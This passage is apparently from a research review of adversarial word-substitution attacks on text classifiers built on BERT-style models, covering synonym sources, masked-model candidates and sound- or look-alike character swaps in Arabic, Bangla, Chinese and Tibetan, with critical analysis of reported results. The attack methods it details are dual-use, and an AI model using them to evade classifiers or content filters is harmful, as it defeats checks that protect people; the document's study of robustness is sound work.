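|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synsets with any word in BabelNet | 83.7% | 93.9% | 75.0% | 17.5% |
| Precision: all dictionary translations | 5.2% | 8.5% | 7.8% | 9.4% |
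| Precision: GPT-5 | 44.3% | 55.3% | 41.8% | 50.5% |
| Precision: ExpandNet | 71.5% | 82.8% | 64.8% | 56.1% |
| Synsets with a correct word from ExpandNet | 69.7% | 66.6% | 44.4% | 28.6% |

The last row counts only synsets for which BabelNet has a word in that language. ExpandNet did worst in Urdu, where it also had the fewest resources. The English-Urdu dictionary had translations for 22,855 English words, compared with 98,377 in the English-Spanish dictionary. Basil and colleagues also used a weaker translation model for Urdu. They looked at 26 cases where its errors had led to errors in ExpandNet's output, and judged GPT's translation better in 17 of them.

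An attacker needs pairs of synonyms, so both words in a pair must be correct. If a share *p* of the projected words is correct and errors are independent, the probability of this is *p*², which is 0.828² ≈ 69% for Spanish and 0.561² ≈ 31% for Urdu. GPT-5 supplied exactly one word per synset in this test, so its output would contain no synonyms, however accurate it was.

The true precision is probably higher, because BabelNet is incomplete. A native speaker helped review 20 Chinese words that had been counted as errors, and 14 were valid. If the same share of all the Chinese errors were valid, precision would rise from 65% to about 89%, though 20 words are a small sample. BabelNet's Urdu entries are also unreliable, since 6.9% of the words in the synsets Basil and colleagues checked were apparently English.

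Developers can also build a tagger for a smaller language without translation, by training a multilingual model on labelled text in a large language and applying it directly to the smaller one. Manafi and Krishnaswamy (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Transfer Robustness to Lower-Resource Languages on Adversarial Datasets*, tested this on 13 language pairs. At recognizing named entities and matching section titles to texts, the transferred models always did worse than models trained on the smaller language. The gap ranged from about 1% to 30% and was smallest for closely related languages such as Spanish and Asturian. Manafi and Krishnaswamy had wanted to use WordNet for some of their word swaps, but languages such as Aragonese had no wordnet.

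Shared vocabulary seems to explain part of the success with names. In the Asturian test data, 48% of the names also occurred in the Spanish training data, compared with 5% for Hindi and Arabic, which use different scripts. Borrowing therefore probably works best for languages with a large, closely related neighbour, which many low-resource languages lack.

### Wordnets written by language models

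Expert lexicographers at Princeton spent years on the English WordNet. *OpenGloss* (2025) used language models to produce an English dictionary of similar breadth within days, for less than $1,000. Bergh and colleagues estimate that a wordnet of reasonable quality for a new language now takes two to three days to build.

One method begins by machine-translating English words, with each word's definition attached so that the translator can tell its senses apart. "Washer", for example, becomes three different German words, for a person, a metal disk and a machine. In principle the method works for any language with machine translation, but quality was lower for Afrikaans than for German, French or Spanish.

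Translation can also remove the synonyms that an attacker needs. "Prudence" and "circumspection" share an English synset, but both became "versigtigheid" in Afrikaans, which left a synset with one word. When Bergh and colleagues asked GPT-4 for synonyms of "versigtigheid", it returned seven. Some were good, but "voorbedagtheid" means premeditation, so substituting it would describe a cautious person as scheming. Another method, which uses a language model to evaluate the proposed words, reached a 93% success rate against a dataset compiled by hand.

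*A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes a large collection of related Turkish word pairs, which is closer to the lists that counter-fitting needs. A language model generated the pairs, and a dictionary was used to help validate them. Models trained on the collection scored about 90% in retrieval and classification. These scores suggest that the pairs are consistent with one another, but are only indirect evidence that Turkish speakers would accept the pairs as synonyms or opposites.

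Human checking is still the expensive part of building these resources. *Towards a Gold Standard for Adjectival Hypernymy* (2026) had three language models propose links between specific and general English adjectives, which human evaluators then checked. Where the models agreed, 13% of the links were still wrong, although English is the language for which such models have the most training text.

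## Arabic and Bangla: language models in place of a synonym lexicon

An attacker without a usable wordnet can take candidate substitutes from a masked language model, which learns to predict missing words from raw text alone. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) tried this in English in *BERT-ATTACK*, using BERT to generate candidates and mainly targeting classifiers built on BERT. Other researchers have since used the same idea in Arabic, Bangla, Hindi and Ukrainian. Most of these attacks still use language-specific tools to check the candidates.

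### BERT-Attack

BERT-Attack ranks words much as TextFooler does, but it masks each word instead of deleting it. To get candidates, Li and colleagues then give BERT the whole unmasked sentence and take the *K* most probable words at each position. They explain this choice with the sentence "I like the cat". If "cat" were masked, BERT could hardly recover it, because "I like the dog" is just as fluent. With "cat" left in, the predictions should stay closer to its meaning. A single pass through BERT also gives candidates for every word. But "dog" is still likely in that position, and this step doesn't rule it out.

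BERT has no single entry for a rare word, so it splits the word into pieces. If it splits a word into three pieces and predicts 50 candidates for each, there are 50³ = 125,000 combinations, most of which are not words. BERT-Attack joins up each combination, uses BERT to score how natural it is, and keeps the best *K*. When Li and colleagues skipped split words instead, the classifier's accuracy after an attack on Yelp reviews rose only from 5.1% to 7.1%. Skipping them would probably weaken the attack more in a language with many inflected forms, or with little text in the model's training data, because the model would split far more of its words.

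BERT-Attack's remaining filters are fewer than TextFooler's, but they are still English. The attack drops stop words on NLTK's list. For sentiment classifiers, it also removes antonyms with a dictionary because, as Li and colleagues write, BERT "does not distinguish synonyms and antonyms". They cite the counter-fitting work of Mrkšić and colleagues for the dictionary. The attack therefore still needs a lexicon for sentiment, the task on which researchers test these attacks most often. It also sets a minimum similarity, measured with the Universal Sentence Encoder, but uses no part-of-speech tagger.

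On accuracy and cost, BERT-Attack did better than TextFooler:

| Texts | Accuracy before | After BERT-Attack | After TextFooler | Words changed: BERT-Attack | Words changed: TextFooler | Queries: BERT-Attack | Queries: TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-length film reviews | 90.9% | 11.4% | 13.6% | 4.4% | 6.1% | 454 | 1,134 |
| AG's News | 94.2% | 10.6% | 12.5% | 15.4% | 22.0% | 213 | 357 |
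| Real and fake news | 97.8% | 15.5% | 19.3% | 1.1% | 11.7% | 1,558 | 4,403 |

The substitutions were less reliable. Li and colleagues acknowledge that BERT's candidates are sometimes antonyms or unrelated words. Mamta and Ekbal (2022), in *Adversarial Sample Generation for Aspect based Sentiment Classification*, describe an earlier attack that changed "built" to "flaws" in a laptop review containing the phrase "quick and has built in virus control". The new sentence is fluent, but it turns praise for the virus control into a complaint, so a classifier is right to change its answer.

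In Li and colleagues' own evaluation, three annotators labelled 91% of the original film reviews correctly and 85% of the altered ones. For textual entailment, the figure fell from 90% to 70%. In one premise, the attack changed "Some rooms have balconies" to "Many rooms have balconies", which is a different claim. Dyrmishi and colleagues' readers gave the original label less often to BERT-Attack's reviews than to TextFooler's.

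Li and colleagues also raised *K* and found that the sentence encoder's similarity scores fell by less than 2%. They conclude that the additional candidates are all reasonable. The small drop is weak evidence for this, because the same encoder gives antonyms nearly the same scores as synonyms.

### Arabic

The Arabic wordnet has large gaps. In *Arabic Synonym BERT-based Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Alshahrani, Alshahrani and colleagues (2024) used only language models to find replacement words. They describe their study as the first on word-level attacks in Arabic. The two earlier Arabic studies had only altered characters, for instance by swapping letters that learners of the language often confuse.

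The attack is black-box and uses the classifier's scores. It removes stop words and punctuation, then ranks the remaining words by deleting each in turn. AraBERT, a BERT model trained on Arabic, generates 50 candidate replacements for each important word. CAMeLBERT, another Arabic model, tags parts of speech so that the attack can reject ungrammatical candidates. A multilingual sentence encoder trained on translations in more than 50 languages then compares the new text with the original, and the attack requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.80.

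Alshahrani and colleagues warn that the quality of the altered texts depends on these three models. The tagger may be a poor match for some of the texts. Judging by its full name, CAMeLBERT-CA POS-EGY, it is a Classical Arabic model adapted to Egyptian Arabic, while one of the two datasets is mostly in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language.

That dataset contains 93,000 hotel reviews from Booking.com with four labels, from "poor" to "excellent". The other contains 50,000 social media posts in Arabic dialects, labelled positive, neutral or negative. The targets were a CNN, an LSTM and a classifier built on AraBERT. Alshahrani and colleagues attacked 1,000 texts from each dataset:

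| Texts | Classifier | Accuracy on test set | Texts whose label changed | Mean score before | Mean score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | CNN | 75% | 50% | 32.1% | 32.1% |
| Hotel reviews | LSTM | 80% | 51% | 34.8% | 33.9% |
| Hotel reviews | AraBERT | 83% | 51% | 88.6% | 73.9% |
| Dialect posts | CNN | 77% | 30% | 45.2% | 39.3% |
| Dialect posts | LSTM | 83% | 25% | 47.5% | 41.7% |
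| Dialect posts | AraBERT | 86% | 26% | 90.6% | 63.6% |

The paper calls the last two columns "accuracy before attack" and "accuracy after attack", but it calculates them as the mean of the classifier's prediction scores. They measure confidence, so they aren't comparable with the accuracies in English studies. Alshahrani and colleagues conclude from AraBERT's larger drops that it is more vulnerable than the two older networks. The share of changed labels doesn't support this, since it is nearly the same for all three classifiers. The CNN's mean score on hotel reviews before the attack was also only a little above the 25% expected from guessing among four labels, so it had little room to fall.

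The attack changed the classifier's label for more hotel reviews than dialect posts. Alshahrani and colleagues attribute this to the looser grammar and spelling of the dialects, but there are simpler explanations. The posts average only 10 words, half as many as the reviews, so the attack has fewer words to try. The hotel labels are also steps on a scale, so changing the label from "excellent" to "good" counts as a success, whereas an attack on English film reviews has to turn positive into negative.

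The paper prints four altered texts in translation:

| Original | Altered | Label before | Label after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Exceptional, very comfortable hotel" | "Excellent, very comfortable hotel" | excellent | good |
| "Good, beautiful reception" | "Excellent, beautiful reception" | good | excellent |
| "May God have mercy on Nadine" | "May God protect Nadine" | negative | positive |
| "may God perpetuate them" (of good days) | "God is always there" | positive | neutral |

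Only the first swap exposes a clear error by the classifier. The second makes the reviewer's opinion of the hotel more positive, and the label changes to match. The third replaces a phrase people use about the dead with a wish for someone living, which makes a condolence message read like a friendly greeting. The fourth replaces a verb with an adjective in the Arabic, although the part-of-speech check should have prevented that.

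Four native speakers, two of them with degrees in Arabic, nevertheless rated 150 altered hotel reviews at about 4.3 to 4.4 out of 5 for similarity in meaning to the originals. The altered reviews' grammar ratings were 94.5% to 98% as high as those of the originals. But the raters were judging "similarity", the word that Morris and colleagues blamed for inflated scores in English, and they did not say which label each text deserved. They also did not see any of the dialect posts, where the meaning changed in both printed examples.

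### Bangla

Bangla has more than 230 million speakers, but it lacks many of the resources that attacks on English classifiers rely on. In *destroR*, Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (2025) built three attacks on Bangla sentiment classifiers without a synonym lexicon. Only one substitutes single words. It deletes each word in turn to rank the words by importance, masks an important one, and uses XLM-R, a multilingual model that covers 100 languages, to fill the gap.

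The other two attacks rewrite the whole sentence. One uses a version of the Bangla text generator BanglaT5 that was trained to paraphrase. The other translates the sentence into English and back to change its wording. In one case, "in a word, extraordinary" came back as "it is unbelievable", and the label changed from positive to neutral. Back-translation needs no synonyms or taggers, but it needs good translation in both directions, and sometimes the sentence comes back unchanged.

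To check that altered texts keep their meaning, Ahmed and colleagues use the multilingual sentence encoder LaBSE and require a similarity of at least 0.7. They chose it because it works much better outside English than earlier encoders, but they caution that it can overrate the similarity of very short Bangla texts, which are common in social media data. They did not have Bangla speakers systematically rate the altered texts, though they noticed that one of the successful paraphrases they print had changed the meaning. One of the word swaps turned a sentence about what someone said into one about how they said it.

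They tested the attacks twice. First they attacked one classifier built on BanglaBERT, using texts from the dataset it had learned from and from a set of YouTube comments it had not seen. Then they attacked five different models that they had already hardened by adding altered texts to the training data. The second test also included TextFooler and BAE, the attack that fills gaps with BERT. These are the success rates:

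| Attack | BanglaBERT, YouTube comments | BanglaBERT, familiar dataset | Hardened models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 12.8% | 13.4% | 15.3% |
| Back-translation | 17.8% | 13.9% | 21.5% |
| Word swap with XLM-R | 25.6% | 30.5% | 0.2% |
| TextFooler | – | – | 32.1% |
| BAE | – | – | 54.2% |

The word swap was the strongest of the three new attacks in the first test and almost useless in the second. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that XLM-R's replacement words stop working once a classifier has trained on altered Bangla texts, and they recommend taking candidates from a model made for Bangla or other Indian languages. But training on similar swaps can't explain the drop, because the swap also reached only 0.2% against models that had trained on paraphrases alone. The search may be part of the problem, since the algorithm as printed never combines two replacements in the same sentence,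 while TextFooler and BAE keep adding replacements until the label changes.

BAE's 54.2% is also hard to interpret, because the texts it altered in English often no longer fit their original label, and nobody checked the Bangla ones. Ahmed and colleagues describe the two older attacks as aiming only to flip the label. It is also unclear where TextFooler got its Bangla synonyms, because its vectors are English and the description of the test does not identify a source.

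Training on altered text seems to help a little. BAE succeeded 56.2% of the time against models trained on paraphrases and 51.7% against models trained on every kind of altered text. Ahmed and colleagues have not yet run the same test on the undefended models, so the total benefit is unknown. In the Arabic study, the same kind of training raised AraBERT's mean score under attack by only two to three points.

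BAE succeeded less often against MuRIL, a model for Indian languages in general, than against models made specifically for Bangla. Its success rate was 40.2% against MuRIL, 58.6% against BanglaBERT, and 64.2% against BanglishBERT, which also covers text that mixes Bangla and English. Ahmed and colleagues think MuRIL depends less on single words because it has a larger vocabulary of word pieces.

### Nearest words in a multilingual model

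Manafi and Krishnaswamy could not rely on wordnets, so they replaced a word with the one whose vector in multilingual BERT or XLM-R had the highest cosine similarity to its own. They got each vector by giving the model the word without a surrounding sentence. Their method therefore does not use context, which is BERT-Attack's main advantage over a fixed synonym list.

They illustrate the results with English words:

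| Original | Multilingual BERT | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|
| female | woman | woman |
| journalist | lawyer | activist |
| bred | lived | assistant |
| defeated | won | defeating |
| hijackers | triumphs | males |

The method could choose only among words in the test data, which limited how good the matches could be. Even so, "won" is close to the opposite of "defeated", and few of the others would work as synonyms. In Persian, a native speaker found that the nearest words often rhymed or shared a piece of spelling, such as *mârk* (brand) and *mârd* (evil). Manafi and Krishnaswamy infer that the models give too much weight to shared pieces when they compare words in Persian, and perhaps in other smaller languages.

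Manafi and Krishnaswamy replaced words that the smaller language shared with a larger related language, to see how far a model relied on that shared vocabulary. They did not search for the swaps that would do the most damage to a classifier. They also accepted substitutes that were not synonyms, such as "mother" for "sister" in "I see my sister that day". This may suit their purpose, but an attacker could not assume that such a swap keeps the label.

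The swaps made models trained on the smaller language less accurate at matching section titles to Wikipedia texts, by an average of 5.4 points for multilingual BERT and 7.6 for XLM-R. In Breton, random replacements lowered accuracy about as much as the supposedly similar ones, so choosing words by cosine similarity seems to have helped little. XLM-R did worse on Sicilian, which was missing from its training data but not from multilingual BERT's. After further training on Sicilian titles, XLM-R chose the right title out of four in 40.0% of cases, compared with 64.3% for multilingual BERT.

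The method uses no filters that require a tagger or sentence encoder, but it does need a stop-word list for each language. Manafi and Krishnaswamy took these lists from a public collection.

### An attack without language-specific rules

Mamta and Ekbal attacked classifiers that label the sentiment towards one aspect of a product, such as the boot time of a laptop. An earlier attack on this kind of classifier relied on English misspellings and on replacing letters with similar-looking digits. Mamta and Ekbal say their own method uses no language-specific rules, and they tested it in English and Hindi.

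It ranks words with SHAP, which hides many different combinations of words and averages each word's effect on the score. Like ranking by deletion, this step is independent of the language. A masked language model then replaces an important word. If the word is part of the aspect (the subject of the opinion), the attack keeps it and inserts a new word next to it, so "the fonts are small" can become "the available fonts are tiny". This prevents the attack from changing the aspect, which a version of BERT-Attack adapted to Hindi had done in 27.4% of sentences.

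The attack cut accuracy from 76.8% to 11.0% in English and from 74.7% to 20.4% in Hindi. It skips stop words, rejects candidates with a different part of speech and requires a sentence similarity above 0.8. These rules may be the same in every language, but to run the attack in Hindi, Mamta and Ekbal needed a Hindi part-of-speech tagger, a language model that covered Hindi and an encoder that could compare Hindi sentences, all of which were available. In most low-resource languages, an attacker would have to drop the part-of-speech check, and perhaps the others.

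The filters also miss errors in English, where the tools are best. One altered sentence reads "the apple engineers have not until discovered the standard delete key". Three annotators who knew both languages well rated 100 English examples but no Hindi ones. Their labels agreed with the intended sentiment for 80% of this attack's texts and 71% of BERT-Attack's.

### How much text a language model needs

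Masked language models extend these attacks to more languages. Multilingual BERT was trained on 104 languages and XLM-R on 100, about three times the number that have a curated wordnet. But that is still less than 2% of the world's languages, and fewer than the number with fastText vectors. A language's presence in the training data doesn't guarantee good candidates. XLM-R was trained on 8.4 GiB of Bangla, or about 525 million tokens, and Ahmed and colleagues still considered its suggestions too weak.

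Many languages have much less digital text. According to *Multilingual Knowledge Transfer under Data Constraints via Lexical Interventions* (2026), FineWeb2, a large collection of web text, contains only 96 million tokens of Yoruba. According to the paper, such shortages also make machine translation unreliable, so an attacker could not simply switch to back-translation. Languages with little digital text usually have few annotators and dictionary projects as well, so they tend to lack both lexicons and language models. Like word vectors, a masked language model always returns a list of candidates, however little it has learned about the word, so the attack still runs.

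### Large language models as a source or judge of synonyms

Large language models learn from far more text than BERT did, and an attacker can ask them to suggest a synonym or judge a substitution. Lent doubted in 2025 that this would help much in low-resource languages. Some evidence from that year suggested that it might not help much even in high-resource ones. *Multilingual LLMs Struggle to Link Orthography and Semantics in Bilingual Word Processing* (2025) tested five models, including Llama 3.1 and Mistral, on judgments of word meaning in English, French, German and Spanish, and they mostly scored below 65%. These models are now old, and because they scored poorly in English too, the result does not show a particular weakness in low-resource languages.

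Newer results are more favourable, at least for some languages. Basil and colleagues repeated their comparison of GPT-5 and ExpandNet on a collection of English texts about five times as large, with these results:

| | French | Spanish | Chinese | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5: precision | 56.7% | 59.2% | 51.1% | 45.7% |
| ExpandNet: precision | 63.4% | 75.8% | 56.4% | 46.6% |
| GPT-5: concepts with a correct word | 56.7% | 59.2% | 51.1% | 45.7% |
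| ExpandNet: concepts with a correct word | 67.9% | 63.2% | 43.0% | 24.6% |

GPT-5 was least precise in Urdu, the language with the fewest resources. Even there, its precision nearly matched ExpandNet's and it found a correct word for nearly twice as many concepts, so it was the better source. However, the test includes only concepts for which BabelNet has an Urdu word, and these may be easier than average.

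*LLM Probe* (2026) tested language models on Tigrinya, a Semitic language with far fewer resources than Urdu. Models of the type behind most chatbots did well at lexical alignment, a test of word-level knowledge, but less well at translation. This also suggests that a model may know some vocabulary in a language with few resources, but it doesn't show that the model can replace a word in a sentence without changing the meaning.

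Judging candidate words may be easier than proposing them, and a model that judges them would be most useful for rejecting opposites. *Evaluating Semantic Relation Knowledge through Bidirectional Relation Prediction from Gloss Pairs* (Cao, Nohejl and Yanaka, 2026) tested whether 17 language models could identify how the meanings in a pair of definitions were related. Each model saw every pair in both orders and had to answer consistently. The definitions were in English, Greek, Romanian, Turkish and Japanese.

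The models did better on opposites than on any other relation. On average, they recognized 50% of the opposite pairs in both orders, and 73% after seeing five worked examples. GPT-5.6 Luna had the best result, with an F1 score of 0.72, but its score fell to 0.46 with examples. F1 combines precision with the share of true cases found, and a perfect score is 1. Among the models that beat chance overall, performance varied little between languages.

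The models also mislabelled other relations as opposition. In more than half of the cases where a model consistently misclassified a general term and a more specific one, such as "animal" and "bird", it labelled them opposites. An attacker who used the model to filter out antonyms would lose some usable candidates, but this would harm the attack less than letting antonyms through.

The test included only 78 pairs of opposites and no low-resource language. Cao and colleagues also turned off the models' reasoning and allowed only a one-digit answer, so current models may well do better in normal use. The researchers left out synonyms because synonyms share a definition, which would make the task trivial within a language. An attacker would still have to check whether a model can tell synonyms from words that are only related, such as "cat" and "dog", in the classifier's language.

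## Chinese and Tibetan: other lexicons, word boundaries and script

Chinese has a large lexicon, several language models and plenty of digital text. An attack made for English still fails at the first step, because it splits text into words at spaces, and Chinese is written without spaces between words.

### Where one word ends and the next begins

Some Chinese words consist of one character and many of two or more, and nothing in the writing shows where a word ends. As an illustration, take a sentence that might appear on a shopping site, 乒乓球拍卖完了 (*pīngpāng qiú pāi mài wán le*). A reader can cut it in two ways:

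| Cut | Word by word | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 乒乓球拍 / 卖 / 完了 | ping-pong bats / sell / finished | The ping-pong bats are sold out. |
| 乒乓球 / 拍卖 / 完了 | ping-pong balls / auction / finished | The ping-pong balls have all been auctioned. |

The character 拍 (*pāi*) ends the word for "ping-pong bats" in the first cut and begins the word for "auction" in the second. Suppose the customer meant that the bats had sold out, but the attacker's program chose the second cut. To rank "auction", the attacker deletes 拍卖, which removes both the verb "sell" and the last character of "bats", so the change in score doesn't measure the influence of any word the customer wrote. Substitution fails too, because even a perfect lexicon would supply synonyms for "auction", all of which would change the customer's meaning.

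An attacker could replace single characters instead of whole words, but that breaks up words of more than one character. *Expanding Scope* (Liu, Cai and Qi, 2023) therefore splits its texts into words with Jieba, a free Chinese segmentation program, before changing anything. The paper does not report how often Jieba split a text in the wrong place.

### HowNet

To find synonyms, Liu and colleagues replaced WordNet with HowNet, a lexicon of more than 100,000 Chinese and English words. HowNet describes each sense of a word with a few sememes, or basic units of meaning, from a fixed list of about 2,000. It does not group words into sets of synonyms, as WordNet does.

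Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019) had already used HowNet in an attack, described in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*. The attack accepts a word as a candidate substitute if one of the word's senses has exactly the same sememes as one of the original word's senses. As an invented example, suppose HowNet described one sense of "doctor" as {human, medical, cure} and another as {human, degree}. "Physician" would be a candidate if it had a sense with the first description. As with WordNet, the lookup would offer it even where "doctor" meant a doctor of philosophy.

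Zang and colleagues tested the attack only in English, where it also needs a part-of-speech tagger and a program that finds lemmas and restores inflected forms. One of their examples replaces "pie" in a sentence about a pie dish. WordNet has no synonym for "pie", while HowNet gives more than 60 candidates, including "cake", "cheese", "popcorn" and "ham". Zang and colleagues consider many of these appropriate, but ham is not a kind of pie. HowNet's sememes for "pie" are evidently so broad that many other foods match.

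A source this generous raises the success rate. These are their results against BERT with the same greedy search each time:

| Source of candidates | Candidates per word, full-length film reviews | Success, full-length film reviews | Success, film-review sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted word vectors and a language model | 3.4 | 62.5% | 56.2% |
| WordNet | 3.6 | 73.0% | 64.6% |
| HowNet | 13.9 | 80.5% | 74.8% |

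Zang and colleagues' own search moves each of 60 altered texts towards the best versions found so far. With HowNet, it succeeded on 98.7% of full-length reviews. Human readers gave the intended label to 72.0% of its altered sentences, compared with 90.0% of the originals. Dyrmishi and colleagues, who tested the same attack under the name PSO, got a figure below 72.0%.

### Exchanging the English parts

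Liu and colleagues kept the search of the English attacks and exchanged the parts that depend on the language:

| Part of the attack | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the text | spaces and punctuation | Jieba |
| Synonyms | WordNet or adjusted vectors | the five closest words in HowNet |
| Words that fit the context | BERT | XLM-R |
| Words to leave alone | English stop words | Chinese stop words |
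| Meaning check | Universal Sentence Encoder | its multilingual version, minimum similarity 0.9 |
| Grammar check | part-of-speech tagger | none |

The ranking needed no replacement. They chose XLM-R as the masked language model because it can predict a word of several characters, while models such as MacBERT predict one character at a time. They use HowNet more loosely than Zang and colleagues, because the five closest words need not have the same sememes as the original word.

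The two classifiers under attack were each about 90% accurate. One, based on BERT, sorted online shopping reviews into positive and negative. The other, based on RoBERTa, sorted articles from a Chinese news site by topic. The paper calls the second task entailment, but the labels are topics such as sports and finance.

### Characters that sound or look alike

Liu and colleagues added two attacks that don't use synonyms. The sound-alike attack replaces a character with another that sounds the same. This imitates a common typing mistake, since many people type Chinese in Pinyin, the standard spelling in Latin letters, and then pick a character. In one review, the attack changed 不好 ("not good") to 部好 ("department good"), both pronounced *bù hǎo*, and made one similar swap. After the two swaps, the classifier's label changed from negative with 99% confidence to positive with 89%.

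The look-alike attack replaces a character with one that shares part of its shape. For example, it changed 没吃 ("haven't eaten") to 投吃 ("throw eat").

To find such characters, an attacker needs a table of pronunciations and a table of the parts that make up each character. Neither table would help with Arabic or Tibetan. Some characters have several readings, which complicates the pronunciation table. 行 is *háng* in the word for "bank" but *xíng* in the word for "walk", so a replacement based on the wrong reading would not sound like the original. Liu and colleagues found that such mistakes produced some false successes.

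The attack replaces "not" with 部 ("department"), which is not a synonym, and relies on readers noticing the mistake and recovering the original word. It therefore tests whether a classifier tolerates typing errors. These errors are harder to correct than English misspellings because 部 is an ordinary character, so a program can recognize it as wrong only from the context.

### Success rates and human ratings

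Liu and colleagues attacked 500 texts with each method. Four volunteers rated 30 altered texts per method, all of which had passed the meaning check. They used a scale from 1 to 5 to rate fluency and whether the original label still fitted.

| Attack | Reviews: success without meaning check | Reviews: success with check | Reviews: label fits | Reviews: fluency | News: success with check | News: label fits | News: fluency |
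|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HowNet | 81.2% | 56.5% | 2.94 | 2.69 | 75.0% | 3.10 | 3.07 |
| XLM-R | 53.7% | 48.0% | 3.41 | 3.70 | 75.8% | 3.20 | 3.90 |
| Sound-alike | 74.1% | 49.6% | 4.44 | 4.31 | 86.2% | 4.43 | 3.57 |
| Look-alike | 43.2% | 31.0% | 3.75 | 3.31 | 59.8% | 3.90 | 3.73 |
| All four combined | 96.0% | 87.5% | 3.13 | 2.94 | 98.0% | 2.97 | 3.43 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that English attacks can produce high-quality texts in Chinese. The ratings support this for sound-alike swaps but hardly for HowNet. Of the four single methods, HowNet had the highest success rate on reviews but the lowest ratings. They attribute the low ratings to the classifiers' resistance to common synonyms, which means the attack succeeds mainly with unusual ones. In a headline about an anime director, for example, HowNet supplied a word for the lead player in a band.

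Other HowNet swaps do expose a classifier error. One review called a screen's colours "terrible" and advised against buying it. The attack replaced "terrible" with the milder "mediocre", and the classifier labelled the review positive even though it still advised against buying the screen.

Like BERT in English, XLM-R could suggest replacements that changed the meaning. In a hotel review, it changed a complaint of "no Wi-Fi" (没有Wi-Fi) to "use Wi-Fi" (使用Wi-Fi). The label changed from negative to positive, but the new text no longer contained the complaint. The paper's English translation reads "There is no WiFi" for both versions, so a reader who knows no Chinese would think the swap kept the meaning.

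Script-based swaps can change the correct label too. In one headline, the attack replaced the first character of the word for "should" with a similar-sounding one that means "win", and the topic changed from culture to sports. Such cases seem less common, since the volunteers gave the sound-alike texts the best label ratings on both datasets.

The meaning check lowered the success rate of every kind of attack on reviews but made almost no difference on news. The HowNet attack succeeded on 74.9% of news texts without the check and 75.0% with it, although the attack replaced more than a third of the words. A minimum similarity of 0.9 should have rejected some of those texts, so the check may not have worked as intended.

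When Liu and colleagues trained the review classifier further on altered reviews, the combined attack's success rate fell from 87.5% to 60.3%, a clearer benefit than the Arabic and Bangla studies found.

They are optimistic that others can adapt the attacks to more languages by replacing parts in the same way, but nearly every part already had a Chinese replacement.

### Tibetan before the look-alike attack

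Tibetan has about seven million speakers. Its script puts a small mark, the *tsheg*, between syllables but does not mark word boundaries. *Towards the Roof of the World* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that China published national standards for segmenting Tibetan and tagging its parts of speech only in 2018. *Tibetan Language and AI* (Huang, Tashi and colleagues, 2025) lists a public part-of-speech dictionary but no wordnet. It also finds that multilingual models for comparing sentences lack a solid grounding in Tibetan.

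The first Tibetan attack, TSAttacker, avoids segmentation by replacing syllables instead of words. Cao, Dawa and colleagues (2024), in *Pay Attention to the Robustness of Chinese Minority Language Models!*, took 7,652 syllable vectors from the fastText project, after removing entries such as "MP3". A syllable's candidate substitutes are those whose vectors lie within 45 degrees of its own. The attack then uses the PWWS formula to choose a substitute for each syllable and the order in which to replace them.

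Many Tibetan words have several syllables, so replacing one syllable is rather like replacing "straw" in "strawberry" with "hay". The vectors are also not counter-fitted, and no filter checks grammar or meaning.

Cao and colleagues tested TSAttacker on classifiers built from CINO, a multilingual model for minority languages in China. With the base version of CINO, the accuracy of a news-title classifier with twelve topics fell from 67.3% to 30.9%. On a sentiment dataset, accuracy fell from 74.3% to 51.9%, yet the paper gives a success rate of 63.8%. The numbers fit together only if this rate covers every changed label, including cases where the classifier was wrong at first and the attack made it right. Let *a* be the share of texts that went from right to wrong, and *b* the share that went from wrong to right. Then

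*a* + *b* = 63.8% and *a* − *b* = 74.3% − 51.9% = 22.4%,

so *a* = 43.1% and *b* = 20.7%. By the usual definition, the attack succeeded on 43.1 / 74.3 ≈ 58% of the correctly classified texts. The fall in accuracy alone would suggest only 30%.

A second attack, TSTricker, takes candidates from two masked language models, one for syllables and one for words. According to *Multi-Granularity Tibetan Textual Adversarial Attack Method Based on Masked Language Model* (2024), it changed the label of more than 90.6% of texts and reduced accuracy by at least 28.7 points.

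### Comparing pictures of syllables

*TSCheater* (Cao, Gesang and colleagues, 2024) replaces Tibetan syllables with visually similar ones instead of using synonyms. Many Tibetan consonants look alike, and vowel signs take up little of a syllable, so most syllables have several lookalikes that a typist could easily produce by mistake. The rules for combining letters are too complicated for a simple list of such pairs, so *TSCheater* finds them by comparing images of syllables.

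They drew 18,833 syllables in white on black, in the same font on images of the same size. They subtracted each image's average brightness from its pixels, treated the results as a vector, and used the cosine between two vectors as the visual similarity. Identical images score 1, and the attack accepts a syllable as a candidate if its score is above 0.8.

The attack can also replace whole words, which requires a Tibetan segmentation program. It forms new words by combining near-doubles of the original word's syllables, and scores each new word by multiplying the syllables' scores, with an unchanged syllable counting as 1. Two replacements that score 0.9 each give 0.81, so the new word is a candidate. Scores of 0.9 and 0.85 give 0.765, so the attack rejects the word. The PWWS formula again determines which replacements to make and in what order.

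The syllable version needs only a list of syllables and a font, with no synonym list, tagger or sentence encoder. A computer can build the whole table without annotators, which makes the method attractive for a language with few resources. Cao and colleagues expect it to work for related scripts, such as the Devanagari used for Hindi, but they tested only Tibetan.

These are the results against the base version of CINO. The first two columns give the fall in accuracy in percentage points, and the others refer to news titles:

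| Attack | News titles | Sentiment | Letters changed | Visual similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSAttacker | 36.5 | 22.4 | 5.1 | 0.56 |
| TSTricker, syllables | 54.1 | 47.3 | 5.3 | 0.57 |
| TSTricker, words | 55.7 | 42.0 | 13.0 | 0.42 |
| TSCheater, syllables | 56.2 | 43.9 | 2.6 | 0.80 |
| TSCheater, words | 57.0 | 45.4 | 4.0 | 0.61 |

TSCheater was about as effective as TSTricker but changed far fewer letters. Its texts also look the most like the originals, as expected from an attack that selects for visual similarity.

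Cao and colleagues go further and claim that syllables that look alike have similar meanings. This is implausible as a general rule, since "boat" and "boot" look alike in English but have unrelated meanings. Their evidence is a similarity score from a Tibetan version of BERT. On news titles, TSCheater's syllable version scored 0.974 and TSAttacker scored 0.968, so the score barely differs between an attack that changes a few letters and one that replaces whole syllables. A better argument for TSCheater, which also applies to Chinese sound-alikes, is that a reader can often see what the writer meant.

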